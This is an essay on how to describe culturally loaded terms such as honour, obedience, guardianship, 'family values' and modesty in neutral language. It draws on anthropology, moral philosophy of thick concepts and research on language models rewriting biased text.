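Julian Pitt-Rivers, who did his fieldwork in an Andalusian hill town, described honour as a person's value both in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society, which may accept or reject his claim to worth. His essay appeared in *Honour and Shame* (1965), a collection edited by J. G. Peristiany that also covered Greek shepherds, Cypriot villagers, the Kabyle of Algeria and Egyptian Bedouin. Many readers took from it a picture of families competing for reputation, in which men won honour by courage and by protecting their relatives, women kept it by sexual restraint, and one person's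 disgrace could dishonour the whole family. In this picture, people enforced the rules mostly through gossip and ridicule, with violence as a last resort.

In a lecture published thirty years later, Pitt-Rivers (1997) said that the criteria for honour vary with the country and with a person's social status, and that a man's honour is not at all the same as a woman's, although some general moral and financial obligations apply to both.

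Michael Herzfeld objected to the word "honour" itself in 1980. He compared two Greek communities, one on Rhodes and one on Crete, and argued that scholars were using "honour" and "shame" to translate local terms that worked differently in each place. If even these two communities didn't share one concept of honour, a code for the entire Mediterranean looked like a product of the translation. Herzfeld wanted anthropologists to describe each local vocabulary before comparing them.

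Unni Wikan added a different objection in 1984, based on her fieldwork in Cairo and in Sohar, a town in Oman. People there talked constantly about what was shameful and much less about honour, which she took to be more of a theorist's word than theirs. One married woman she knew in Sohar was seeing other men, and the neighbours knew it. On the standard account she should have lost all her standing, but the neighbours, who thought her behaviour was wrong, still visited her because she was hospitable and good company.

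Coombe (1990), in *Barren Ground*, asks whose view of honour the classic studies record. Her main example is J. K. Campbell's 1964 book on the Sarakatsani, the Greek shepherds described in Peristiany's collection. Campbell presents honour as a game whose rules all the families accept and reaffirm whenever they compete or gossip. Coombe doubts that the game looks the same to a fifth daughter or a disgraced wife. Campbell records that women talked among themselves about their dislike of sex and sympathised with a bride-to-be who planned to bring a knife and castrate her husband. Someone who assumes that everyone shares the code might conclude that these women had absorbed the ideal of female shame so well that they couldn't enjoy sex. Coombe thinks they may equally have been protesting, and may have known their words could be taken either way.

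Her objection applies to ordinary sentences such as "The Sarakatsani value honour." That is probably true of the men who led the households. It may be true of the women too, but Campbell's evidence doesn't settle that, and the sentence is worded as though it did.

Stewart (2000) also defends the translation in *What Is Honor?*, a study of Bedouin customary law, in which a man can lose his *'ard* by abandoning his companions in a fight or breaking a promise he made on it. Stewart had no doubt that speakers of the major European languages who came to know the Bedouin would translate the word as "honour", however dictionaries of literary Arabic define it. He analyses honour as a right to respect. Two societies can both recognise such a right and disagree completely about how someone loses it, so Stewart may be right about the Bedouin and Herzfeld about the Greeks.

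In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion* describes psychological research in which people of both sexes and in different cultural groups connected honour with integrity. Even seven-year-olds said it was about keeping your word and telling the truth. Honour based on the family's reputation varied most between cultures. Someone who hears that a family "cares about honour" might therefore picture people who pay their debts when the speaker is thinking of a daughter's curfew.

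In *Veiled Sentiments* (1986), Lila Abu-Lughod found that honour and modesty were closely connected among the Awlad 'Ali, Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert. Men earned respect by being independent and supporting their dependants. Women and younger men, who depended on them, could earn it by deferring, provided they seemed to do so by choice. Women veiled in front of men whose standing they recognised and often didn't veil for others. The same women recited short poems about love and loss to close friends, expressing feelings they would have been ashamed to admit in ordinary talk. Abu-Lughod presents the poems and the code of honour and modesty as equally real parts of their lives.

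She later criticised the category of the "honour crime", which usually means relatives killing a woman because they believe she has disgraced them. Middle East Forum's *Columbia Professor* is an account of her 2010 lecture, reposted by an organisation that opposes her politics. It reports that she accepted that campaigns against such crimes might bring useful reforms, but warned against treating certain acts as a distinctive, cultural form of violence. If a man in Manchester kills his wife because she is leaving him, for example, the newspapers call him jealous or controlling. If a man in Amman does the same, they may blame his culture, and few of them mention his drinking, his debts or the police who sent her home.

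Other scholars find the category useful. In *Crimes of Honor and the Construction of Gender in Arab Societies*, Abu-Odeh examines how Arab penal codes have given crimes of honour a legal form. She connects these crimes with the demand that women remain virgins until marriage, which she treats as a practice that regulates gender. If the law distinguishes these killings from others, a writer who refuses to group them together will struggle to explain the law.

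Many campaigners accept the category but dislike the name "honour killing", because it seems to grant the killer's excuse. Some official texts put "so-called" in front of it. "Honour" is a word of praise, and it is hard to keep that praise from extending to the killing. When a brother says he acted for the family's honour, his neighbours may agree that the family had something worth defending but be horrified that he killed to defend it.

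### Obedience

To obey is to do something because another person told you to. A wife who takes her husband's advice because it is sensible isn't obeying him, and neither is one who happens to want what he wants. The word also suggests that the orders are rightful, which is why "the soldier obeyed the sergeant" sounds normal and "the cashier obeyed the robber" sounds odd. Whether calling someone obedient is a compliment depends on who is obeying whom. English speakers still praise children and dogs for obedience, but many would hear "his obedient wife" as an insult to both spouses.

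For many believers, a wife's obedience is a religious ideal. The Letter to the Ephesians tells wives to submit to their husbands as to the Lord, and tells husbands to love their wives as Christ loved the church. In 1998 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, added to its statement of faith that a wife should submit "graciously to the servant leadership of her husband". Defenders of this teaching stress that it also demands much of the husband, who is supposed to lead by sacrificing himself. Christians who reject this reading often start one verse earlier, where the letter tells believers to submit to one another.

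Muslims have a similar argument over verse 4:34 of the Quran, which describes men as maintaining or standing over women, and righteous women as devoutly obedient. Traditional commentators take this to include obedience to husbands. The American scholar amina wadud argued in *Qur'an and Woman* (1992) that the word for "obedient" means obedient to God, since the Quran also uses it of men elsewhere.

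In the Church of England, a bride using the 1662 Book of Common Prayer promises to "love, cherish, and to obey", while the groom promises to love and cherish. Princess Elizabeth promised to obey in 1947, Lady Diana Spencer left the word out in 1981, and couples today can choose whether to include it. A bride who includes it takes on the duty herself, and it has no legal force. If she breaks the promise, she answers to her conscience, her husband and perhaps her congregation.

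A wife can have a legal duty to obey her husband without having promised to. Such duties have been common in Europe too. The French Civil Code of 1804 said that the husband owed his wife protection and the wife owed her husband obedience, and France repealed the wife's duty only in 1938. Malaysia's Islamic Family Law (Federal Territories) Act 1984, which governs Muslims in Kuala Lumpur, Putrajaya and Labuan, contains a similar exchange. A husband must maintain his wife, but she can lose that maintenance if she "unreasonably refuses to obey the lawful wishes or commands of her husband". The Act's examples include leaving his home against his will and refusing, without a valid reason, to move with him to another. A court has to confirm the loss, and the wife regains her right to maintenance once she complies. A separate section punishes wilful disobedience with a small fine.

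People who defend this arrangement point to the words "unreasonably" and "lawful", and to the husband's duty to support his wife even if she is richer than he is. They think it would be unfair for him to keep paying after she has in effect left the marriage. Some defenders go much further than the Act. The Obedient Wives Club, which a group of Malaysian Muslims launched in 2011, taught that wives who obeyed and pleased their husbands would prevent infidelity, divorce and domestic violence. Sisters in Islam, a Malaysian organisation that wadud helped to establish, objected that this blamed women for their husbands' behaviour. Its members argue from the Quran that marriage should be a partnership, and they want family law to reflect that. Both groups claim to be following Islam, so a report that gives "the Islamic view" of obedience leaves one of them out.

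Obedience can also rest on physical force. In January 2026 the Taliban's supreme leader signed a decree that, according to the UN human rights chief Volker Türk, allows corporal punishment in the home and so legitimises violence against women and children. Reuters' *UN rights chief says Taliban decree expands executions, deepens repression* says that the government hadn't published the detailed provisions and that Reuters couldn't obtain the text. The Taliban's general position is that women's rights are an internal matter. UN Women (2026) reports that Muslim and Afghan legal experts have criticised the decree for legalising violence by private individuals and regard it as contrary to basic Islamic teachings on dignity, justice and equality before the law.

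"She obeyed her husband" is a poor report even when it is accurate, because it could describe an English bride who chose the old vow, a woman in Kuala Lumpur who can't afford to lose her maintenance, or a woman in Kandahar who is afraid of a beating. Readers will probably picture whichever woman they already associate with the word "obeyed".

### Guardianship

In most English-speaking countries, a guardian is someone who makes decisions for a person who can't make them alone, such as an orphaned child or an adult with advanced dementia. The guardian must act in that person's interests. A court usually appoints or supervises the guardian, whose power ends when the child grows up or the adult recovers. People accept this power because without it the person would be neglected.

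When the same word describes a man's authority over his adult sister, it implies the same justification. A reader who hears that a 35-year-old surgeon needs her guardian's permission to marry may vaguely assume he is looking after her, although nobody has claimed she is incapable of anything. Some guardians do pay a woman's bills, negotiate on her behalf and take her side against a bad husband, and defenders of guardianship think "protection" is the correct description.

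"She needs her guardian's permission" is also incomplete unless the writer adds what the permission is for. Under Saudi Arabia's Personal Status Law of 2022, a woman of any age needs a male guardian, normally her father, to conclude her marriage contract. She must also consent, and a court can transfer the guardian's role if he blocks a suitable match that she wants. Since 2019, women over 21 have been able to get a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission. Many older descriptions of Saudi Arabia that are still right about marriage are therefore out of date about travel.

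Saudi women have campaigned both for and against male guardianship. In 2009 Rowdha Yousef and other women started a petition called "My Guardian Knows What's Best for Me", which collected thousands of signatures and asked the king to resist demands for change from liberals and foreigners. In 2016 about 14,000 people signed a petition to end the system, and women posted under the slogan "I am my own guardian". Yousef's supporters saw guardianship as a duty that men owed to women. The later campaigners pointed out that a woman with a cruel or greedy guardian needed his permission to get away from him. Both groups could agree that most fathers are kind, but they disagreed about whether a woman's freedom should depend on that kindness.

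In Afghanistan, "guardian" can mislead in another way. The 2024 law forbids drivers to carry a woman who isn't with an adult male close relative. A footnote in UNAMA (2026) explains that an earlier instruction required a male companion only for journeys of more than 78 kilometres. The footnote translates *mahram*, the term for this companion, as "male guardian", while the Afghanistan Analysts Network translates it as "close relative". The second translation is less loaded and probably closer to the rule, which covers who must travel with the woman, not who decides whether she may go. A grown son can be his mother's companion without having any authority over her plans.

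In practice, Afghan women often need permission as well. A picture caption in The Irish Times' *Barred from education and rarely allowed out, female Afghans have been ‘erased’* (2026) cites a UN report saying that most of them have to ask a male relative before leaving the house. Families can demand this without a statute, so it doesn't show that the law requires permission. An assistant answering a question about travel should distinguish needing a companion from needing permission, because a woman whose brother has agreed to her journey may still be unable to go if he is too busy to accompany her.

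The Taliban also use guardians as enforcers. Clark and Rahimi's *We need to breathe too* reports that the Taliban's 2022 order on dress made a woman's father, husband or brother legally responsible for her clothing, and that he could be punished if she went out with her face uncovered. Outlook India describes a case in which inspectors in Herat held ten women until their guardians and local representatives gave assurances that they would comply. In another, inspectors briefly detained a father because the 12-year-old daughter he was shopping with wasn't wearing a burqa, and told him to buy her one. People who aren't guardians can be punished too. UN News' *A hijab inspection, a slap, a warning letter* (2026) mentions officials stopping a woman for buying groceries alone, and slapping and questioning a shopkeeper for serving her.

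These men have power over their relatives and are under pressure to use it. A father who privately thinks his daughter should dress as she likes may still order her to cover up, because he is the one who will be punished. He may be neither her protector, as "guardian" suggests, nor the one who made the rule, as "oppressor" suggests.

### "Family values"

"Family values" doesn't describe any particular behaviour. Hardly anyone opposes families or values, so a politician who claims to stand for family values is mainly implying that somebody else doesn't. Asking which households the speaker counts as families helps identify who that is.

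In the United States the phrase "family values" grew out of conservative opposition to feminism, abortion and gay rights in the 1970s. When Jimmy Carter's administration planned a national conference on the family, it changed the title to the White House Conference on *Families*, to reflect the variety of American households. Conservatives saw the plural as denying that there was a proper kind of family, and some delegates walked out of the Baltimore session in 1980. By then Jerry Falwell had founded the Moral Majority, which campaigned for what it called the traditional family, meaning a married man and woman with their children.

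The best-known fight came in May 1992, a few weeks after riots in Los Angeles. Vice President Dan Quayle blamed the unrest partly on the breakdown of families, and criticised the television character Murphy Brown for "mocking the importance of fathers by bearing a child alone". Many viewers took this as an attack on single mothers. Quayle's defenders replied that he had been talking about poverty and absent fathers. The following year, the social historian Barbara Dafoe Whitehead argued in *The Atlantic*, under the headline "Dan Quayle Was Right", that children generally did worse when their parents split up or never married.

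Bill Clinton turned the phrase against the government when he accepted the Democratic nomination that July. "Our families have values," he said. "But our government doesn't." He then promised an America that included every traditional, extended, single-parent and foster family. He didn't mention same-sex couples, and in 1996 he signed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied their marriages federal recognition. Many Democrats would now include them and would also call paid leave and affordable childcare family values. They disagree with Falwell about which families deserve support, but they use the phrase much as he did, to praise their own policies and suggest that their opponents are neglecting something important.

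Governments argue over the same singular and plural at the United Nations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society" and entitles it to protection, but doesn't define it. In 1994 a UN conference in Cairo agreed that "various forms of the family exist" in different cultural, political and social systems. When the UN Human Rights Council debated a resolution on the protection of the family in 2014, several European and Latin American states proposed adding that language. Russia moved that the Council take no action on the amendment and won by 22 votes to 20, with 4 abstentions. The resolution then passed by 26 votes to 14, with 6 abstentions, and the Council adopted another the following year.

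The resolutions didn't say that single mothers or same-sex couples are not families. Supporters, including Egypt and Russia, said they wanted to help an institution that raises children, looks after the old and keeps people out of poverty. Many of them have large extended households in mind as well as married couples. Opponents thought the sponsors had kept out the Cairo wording so that governments could go on refusing to recognise other families, especially same-sex ones. They also objected that, whatever the definition of family, human rights belong to individuals, and a state that protects the family as a unit may end up protecting it from a wife who reports her husband or a teenager who runs away.

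Writing that these states "voted to protect the family" adopts the sponsors' description, and writing that they "voted against family diversity" adopts their opponents'. A report can avoid both by quoting the disputed clause and reporting the votes.

The table sets the five terms side by side. Its entries describe common patterns, and each has exceptions.

| Term | What it describes | Who owes it to whom | Who enforces it, and how | Judgement it carries | Main dispute among insiders |
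|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modesty | Restraint in dress, conduct or speech | Mostly women, towards unrelated men; men have lighter duties | Relatives and neighbours through gossip; in some states, inspectors and courts | Restraint is to a woman's credit and is other people's business | Which rules it involves, and whether anyone should impose them |
| Honour | A reputation that others recognise | Each member to the family; men and women by different standards | Neighbours and rivals through respect or ridicule; sometimes relatives through violence | The reputation is worth having and worth defending | What damages it, and whether everyone accepts the code |
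| Obedience | Doing what someone says because they said it | Wives to husbands, and children to parents | Conscience, congregation, loss of maintenance, or force | The person giving orders has a right to give them | Whether religion requires it, and within what limits |
| Guardianship | Authority over another person's decisions or movements | Women need the man's consent or company; he may owe support and answer for their conduct | Families, registrars, drivers and police | The man is protecting someone who needs protection | Whether it is a service to women or a restraint on them |
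| "Family values" | No single behaviour; often marriage between a man and a woman | Citizens and governments, to "the family" | Voters, legislators and UN member states | The speaker's kind of family is good and under threat | Which households count as families |

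## Neutral paraphrase and what it leaves out

The most obvious way to avoid a thick term is to describe what people do instead. Rather than calling a woman modest, a writer can say that she covered her hair when her husband's colleague came to dinner. That works for a single act, but a convention also involves a rule, people who enforce it and reasons for keeping it. The word "modest" suggests all of these, so a writer who leaves it out has to state them.

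### Five questions

A writer can build the paraphrase by answering five questions about the convention behind the word:

1. Who has to do what?
2. In which settings?
3. Who enforces the rule?
4. What happens to someone who refuses?
5. What reasons do people give for it?

The answers should use words that both supporters and opponents of the convention would accept as accurate, even if each side wanted to add something. A husband who supports guardianship may well agree that his wife asks him before she travels, but probably not that he controls her.

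Suppose that the observer who spent a year in the invented community has answered all five questions. The assistant had written, "In this community a modest woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's honour." It could now write:

> Most families here expect a wife to ask one particular man, usually her husband, before she travels or takes a job, and to accept his answer. If she goes without asking, relatives tell her off, neighbours visit less often, and her unmarried sisters get fewer offers of marriage. People who keep the rule say that a wife should not act on her own in such matters and that what she does affects how others treat her relatives.

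| Original | Replacement | Added | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In this community" | "Most families here expect" | Some families don't keep the rule | Nothing |
| "a modest woman" | "a wife" | The rule is for wives | Praise for the woman; what "modest" implies about dress and speech |
| "obeys" | "to ask ... before she travels or takes a job, and to accept his answer" | The occasions when she must ask | The hint that he has a right to decide |
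| "her guardian" | "one particular man, usually her husband" | Who the man usually is | The suggestion that he is looking after her |
| "and so protects" | "If she goes without asking ..." | A scolding, fewer visits, fewer marriage offers | The idea that there is something worth protecting |
| "her family's honour" | "how others treat her relatives" | Nothing | The family's worth in its own eyes |

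The paraphrase uses 77 words to the original's 15. It adds seven pieces of information, any of which could be wrong. These details make the report easier for readers to check, because a neighbour can correct a claim about marriage offers much more easily than a claim about honour. An assistant that has read a great deal about modesty in general and very little about this community can write the original sentence without knowing what happens to a wife who refuses, but it can't honestly write the paraphrase. Language models often fill gaps like this with plausible details, so an assistant that doesn't know the answer to one of the questions should say so.

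Four of the six losses in the table are judgements that the paraphrase was meant to leave out. The other two are facts: the neighbours' idea of modesty extends to dress and speech, and a family's honour includes what it thinks of itself. The paraphrase also drops the original words, so a bride who has read only the new version may not recognise the rule when her mother-in-law tells her to be modest.

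### A new garment and an online photograph

The observer's answers describe cases she has seen, but users will ask about others. Suppose she has noted that the neighbours call a woman's clothes modest if they cover her hair, arms and legs when unrelated men are present. Then a local shop starts selling hooded running suits that cover all of these, but the neighbours call them immodest because they cling. She adds that the clothes must be loose. Next, a woman in a loose dress and headscarf posts a portrait of herself online, where thousands of men she doesn't know can see it, and the neighbours disapprove again. If the observer adds a rule against photographs, she will wrongly expect the neighbours to object to passport photos.

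She keeps having to correct her description because she has recorded what the neighbours praise without asking why they praise it. If she had learned that they think a woman shouldn't invite strangers to look at her, she could have guessed that they would object to a clinging suit and a public portrait but not to a passport photo.

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell used this kind of difficulty to argue that at least some evaluative words can't be separated into a description, which settles what the word applies to, and an attitude added to it. If a word like "modest" could be separated this way, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict how people would use the word in new cases without even trying to understand what they admired. McDowell thought this was impossible for at least some words. Williams repeated the argument, now known as the disentangling argument, in 1985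 and added that the outsider must grasp the point of the evaluation in imagination, though she needn't share it.

R. M. Hare imagined a hard-bitten man who doesn't value kindness but has noticed which qualities other people call kind. Hare thought this man could easily predict that people would also call someone with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumed what he needed to show, that a person can spot the relevant similarities without understanding the evaluation. A woman might wear the same dress in her kitchen and in her portrait, yet people might call it modest only in the kitchen. Hare could reply that the number of strangers looking at the dress is an observable fact, but an observer who didn't understand the evaluation would have no reason to pick that fact out from a hundred other differences.

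Blackburn concedes more. As Blomberg describes his view, an outsider might never find one feature shared by everything people call "funny" or "gross", but people can still use such a word consistently, as long as it worries them when they treat two cases differently and can't point to a difference. The neighbours pass this test if they can explain why they mind the portrait and not the passport photo. Blackburn also thinks most thick terms have a rough descriptive outline, because a word can't guide people's behaviour unless they know roughly what behaviour it is about.

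Blackburn has another reason for wanting to separate description from attitude. He complains that people who call grown women "cute" are admiring them for looking infantile and unthreatening, and he thinks nobody could criticise this if the admiration were inseparable from the look. A campaigner against modesty rules likewise needs to be able to say, "I know which clothes you mean, and I see nothing admirable in wearing them." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Blackburn's opponents could reply that a rough description is enough for this kind of criticism, even if it doesn't settle every case.

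Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that an outsider has to understand the evaluation, but argue that we can still analyse a thick term into a description and a thin term such as "good". McDowell assumes that the description would have to settle every case on its own, and they offer two kinds of analysis in which it doesn't.

In the simpler kind, the description gives only a general type of feature and leaves the rest to evaluation. Elstein and Hurka simplify an analysis of "lewd" by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, so that a lewd act is wrong because of some unspecified feature that involves going beyond limits on sexual display. A matching analysis of "modest" might be:

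To call someone or something modest is to say that they are good and that they have certain features, left unspecified, that are concerned with limiting the attention a person attracts and that make anything that has them good.

Anyone who understands the word "modest" then knows that it concerns attention rather than, say, paying debts. People who share that understanding can still disagree about whether a clinging running suit is modest, because they disagree about which ways of limiting attention are good. Elstein and Hurka see this as a strength. Two people seem to be arguing about the same concept when one thinks a just distribution is equal and the other thinks it should reward merit. The same is true of the neighbour who condemns the suit and the runner who defends it.

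The other kind of analysis has a second evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka say that a courageous person accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so nobody can tell which acts are courageous without deciding which goals are good. Similarly, modesty might mean not seeking attention without a good enough reason. If the woman posted her portrait to advertise her bakery, neighbours who think a wife's business is worthwhile may call the picture modest, while those who don't may call it showing off.

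Jonathan Dancy objects that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to form a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka reply that it would be the wrong concept. The descriptive part of "distributively just" applies to all distributions, including unjust ones. The descriptive part of "modest", on the analysis above, would apply to a burglar who keeps out of sight.

Blomberg concludes that the disentangling argument is remarkably weak for one philosophers use so often, partly because it relies on a contestable intuition about what an imaginary outsider could learn. Even if the argument succeeds, it would refute the claim that a thick term's description alone picks out exactly the things to which people apply the term. It wouldn't refute the weaker claim, separability, that the description can be stated in full without the term's judgement.

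A list of garments therefore isn't enough for a paraphrase, which also needs the answer to the fifth question. "They think a woman shouldn't invite strangers to look at her" describes the neighbours' views, so the campaigner can accept it as readily as the bride can. It won't settle every new case, but the neighbours can't either.

An AI system might predict the neighbours' verdicts about modesty without being able to explain them. Blomberg notes Dancy's argument that network models of the mind show how a person could learn to apply a concept even if its cases share no describable feature. A language model trained on thousands of arguments about modesty could therefore sort new outfits much as the neighbours would and still give a poor account of their reasons.

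### "Cruel" and value-free social science

Social scientists were arguing about neutral description long before Williams called any concepts thick. In essays of 1904 and 1917, Max Weber asked scholars to separate statements of fact from their own practical judgements. They could still hold values and study other people's, and he accepted that a scholar's values influence what she finds worth studying. In his view, she can find out what people want, what they will have to give up for it and whether their aims conflict, but as a scientist she can't tell them what to want. A sociologist who followed Weber could report that guardianship gives a wife financial support and limits where she can work, but would leave others to decide whether that is a fair exchange.

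Leo Strauss, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought this ideal led to dishonest descriptions that leave out part of the truth. In *Natural Right and History* (1953), he imagines a strictly factual account of what people did in concentration camps, by a writer who may not use the word "cruelty". Any sensible reader would see that the acts were cruel, so the account would be "a bitter satire". The writer would also know they were cruel, and would be suppressing that knowledge.

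Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, answered arguments of this kind by distinguishing characterising something from appraising it. A physiologist who calls an animal anaemic is characterising it, because she is judging how far it fits a recognised type. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, she is also appraising the animal's condition. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel accepted that many words are used both to characterise and to appraise, and that people often fail to distinguish these uses, but he saw no reason why the two couldn't be separated.

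Franco (2024), in *A Historical Perspective on Values*, describes a related proposal by Herbert Feigl. If scientists stipulate an observable definition for a value term, as doctors do for "healthy", judgements that use the term can become factual. However, no experiment can show that the definition is correct, and other definitions remain possible. A researcher could define "modest" as "covering the hair and arms" and count modest women accurately, but women who think modesty is mostly about speech could fairly object that she had counted only how women dress.

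Hilary Putnam rejected the sharp divide between facts and values that such proposals depend on. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) he allowed that the distinction is sometimes useful but denied that every claim must fall on one side of it. One of his main examples was "cruel", which can't just mean "causing deep suffering", because surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics and most weren't cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may also be extremely cruel without causing her any obvious pain.

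Elstein and Hurka think they can deal with both cases. They say cruelty depends on motive and involves causing some evil either because one wants it or because one doesn't care. The surgeons did care, and a wasted talent may be an evil even if it doesn't hurt. This is a good answer to Putnam's claim that nobody can analyse "cruel", but it doesn't give Nagel a purely factual description, because someone still has to decide what counts as an evil.

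The dispute matters in practice to anyone reporting a punishment. "Her husband used corporal punishment" doesn't contain the word "cruel", and neither does "Her husband hit her with a cane until she couldn't stand, and went on after she begged him to stop." Strauss might call the second sentence a roundabout way of saying the husband was cruel. He would have a point, but readers of that sentence know what happened and can judge for themselves, while readers of the first can't. A report can usually omit the word "cruel" as long as it keeps the facts that would make people use it.

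### Replacements that judge

A writer who removes one judgement can easily put the opposite one in its place. The assistant's other invented draft, "In this community wives must submit to male control to spare their relatives embarrassment", doesn't praise anyone, but "submit" and "control" make the husband sound oppressive, and "embarrassment" makes the family's loss sound trivial. Academic vocabulary can have the same effect. A researcher who writes that a custom "maintains women's subordination" may have good evidence that wives have less say than their husbands, but most readers will also take her to mean that this is unjust. "Wives ask their husbands before travelling, and husbands don't ask their wives" reports the inequality in terms that supporters of the custom would accept.

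Writers anxious to avoid offence may instead choose phrases so mild that they hide coercion. "Herat has a dress code for women" is accurate but omits that inspectors there arrest women for not wearing a chador. "Families take part in decisions about marriage" could describe parents who give advice or parents who lock their daughter in her room. Phrases such as "women are expected to" and "permission is required" let the writer avoid finding out who expects or requires anything. The questions about enforcement and refusal help to prevent these omissions. They also help when there is no coercion, since a reader who has heard about Herat may otherwise assume the worst about a village where the only penalty is gossip.

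A judgement is hardest to notice when it sounds like a plain fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use Bell's term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that pass as pure descriptions but convey a value judgement. For example, people treat "obesity" as a neutral label, although it carries ideas about discipline, responsibility and worth. In writing about women's dress, "revealing" works the same way. People use it for clothes that show what they think the wearer should cover, which is why hardly anyone calls sandals revealing, although they show most of the foot. "Provocative" is worse, because it treats an onlooker's reaction as a property of the garment.

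Gur-Arieh and colleagues extend Bell's idea to language models with the example of a manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team, but the manager receives only a name and may think he is deferring to an objective assessment. A headteacher who asked a model to pick out the "modest" items in a uniform catalogue could be misled in the same way. The list would look as if it were based on an objective measure, such as hem length, and she wouldn't know whose standard of modesty her school had adopted.

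### "Mutilation", "cutting" and "circumcision"

Some practices have no neutral name. The World Health Organization uses "female genital mutilation" for any procedure that removes part or all of the external female genitals, or otherwise injures them, for non-medical reasons. These range from pricking the genitals with a needle to removing the labia and narrowing the vaginal opening.

English-speaking writers used to call these practices "female circumcision", which presents them as the counterpart of male circumcision. Campaigners thought the comparison made serious injuries sound routine. In 1990 the Inter-African Committee on Traditional Practices, a network of African organisations that oppose the practices, adopted the term "female genital mutilation", and the WHO recommended it to the United Nations the following year. Defenders of the term say "mutilation" makes the gravity of the act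 clear. Some women who have been through it agree, including the Somali-born campaigner Waris Dirie.

Others find "mutilation" insulting. The anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, who chose to undergo initiation in Sierra Leone as an adult, rejects the word for herself and women like her. It also suggests that parents set out to disfigure their daughters, when many believe they are preparing the girls for marriage and adult life.

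"Female genital cutting" became popular partly as a way to avoid this insult, and UNICEF for years used the combined form "female genital mutilation/cutting". "Cutting" is probably the least loaded of the three words, but choosing it still takes a side. In 2005 the Inter-African Committee's Bamako Declaration called for a return to "mutilation", because the Committee's members thought milder terms weakened their campaign. "Cutting" also covers both a nick that heals in a week and an operation that can make childbirth dangerous. The Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity (2019), a group of scholars, wrote of "medically unnecessary genital cutting" in children of any sex, which restores the comparison with boys that "mutilation" had helped to exclude.

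The name someone uses for a practice is a poor guide to what they think of it. The British Parliament plainly disapproved of female genital cutting both when it passed the Prohibition of Female Circumcision Act 1985 and when it replaced that law with the Female Genital Mutilation Act 2003.

The five questions work quite well for an individual case. A writer could say, "When she was seven, a midwife cut off the visible part of her clitoris. Her grandmother had arranged it so that she could marry, and nobody asked the girl." A supporter might object to the emphasis of the last clause and an opponent might want a stronger verb, but neither could call the account inaccurate. The writer still needs a name for the practice in a headline, or in a statistic about how many girls have undergone it, and no paraphrase is short enough for that.

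### How well language models neutralise wording

Wikipedia asks its volunteer editors to write from a "neutral point of view". Editors often note when they have changed a sentence for that reason, so researchers can collect many loaded sentences along with their replacements. Pryzant and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 such pairs and trained systems to make the same changes. In one example, the editor replaced "exposed" with "described" in a sentence about a politician being "exposed" as unprincipled, because "exposed" assumes that he was unprincipled. When an editor had changed only one word, the best systems produced exactly the editor's sentence about 45 per cent of the time. This was a strict test, since a different replacement might have been just as good.

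Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested general-purpose language models on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models correctly judged whether an edit was biased only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some saw bias too often and others too rarely. They were better at rewriting, and removed 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't. Crowdworkers still rated the models' versions as more neutral than the editors' in 70 per cent of cases. However, people can tell that a sentence sounds neutral without knowing whether the rewrite has dropped an important fact.

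Newer models have replaced those, and later work suggests that a neutral tone is now relatively easy to achieve. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used 300 carefully written examples to train a model to answer questions on sensitive topics. The strongest alternative method already scored 97 per cent for overall neutrality, and theirs scored 99. Content improved much more. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60 to 85 per cent, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 69 to 91. A model can therefore score well on neutrality while leaving out much of what a reader needs.

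None of these studies set out to test words like "modest" or "honour", and an instruction to be neutral may be harder to follow where a convention treats women and men differently. Gur-Arieh et al. (2026) discuss a relevant finding by He et al., who asked a panel of models to apply the broad principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its own systems. The models often reached different verdicts on the same case. If models apply the same broad principle differently, telling one to "remove any bias" leaves a great deal to its discretion.

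Wang and colleagues found that models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored real differences between groups. Such a model might change "A wife asks her husband before she travels" to "Spouses consult each other before travelling." The second sentence would be false in the invented community, where husbands don't ask their wives, though many readers would find it more neutral.

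## Quoting the word and saying whose word it is

A paraphrase of "modest" explains what people do but omits the word they use for it. A writer who wants to keep the word can quote it and name the people who use it. This only works if readers can tell the quoted judgement from the writer's own. Quotation marks don't reliably show this, because people use them both to repeat a word and to mock it.

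### One sentence in five forms

Direct quotation reproduces a speaker's whole sentence. Mixed quotation puts marks around a word or phrase inside the writer's own sentence and attributes it to a speaker. Scare quotes look the same but name no speaker, and they usually show that the writer would not have chosen the word. "So-called" has a similar effect and, unlike scare quotes, can be heard. An indirect report, such as "Her neighbours regard her as modest", gives people's opinion but not necessarily their exact words.

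Suppose that an elder in the invented community had said the main part of the sample sentence to the observer. She could report it in any of these forms:

| Form | Sentence | What readers will probably infer about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | An elder told me, "A modest woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's honour." | Very little, except that she thought the elder worth quoting |
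| Mixed quotation | The elder said that a "modest" woman obeys her guardian and so protects her family's "honour". | She is repeating his words, and may be uneasy about two of them |
| Scare quotes | In this community a "modest" woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's "honour". | She doesn't think this is real modesty or real honour |
| "So-called" | In this community a so-called modest woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's so-called honour. | She looks down on the community |
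| Indirect report | Most families here regard a woman who obeys her guardian as modest, and think that she protects her family's honour. | She is passing on information, and may or may not agree |

The right-hand column is informed guesswork about English readers, not the result of an experiment.

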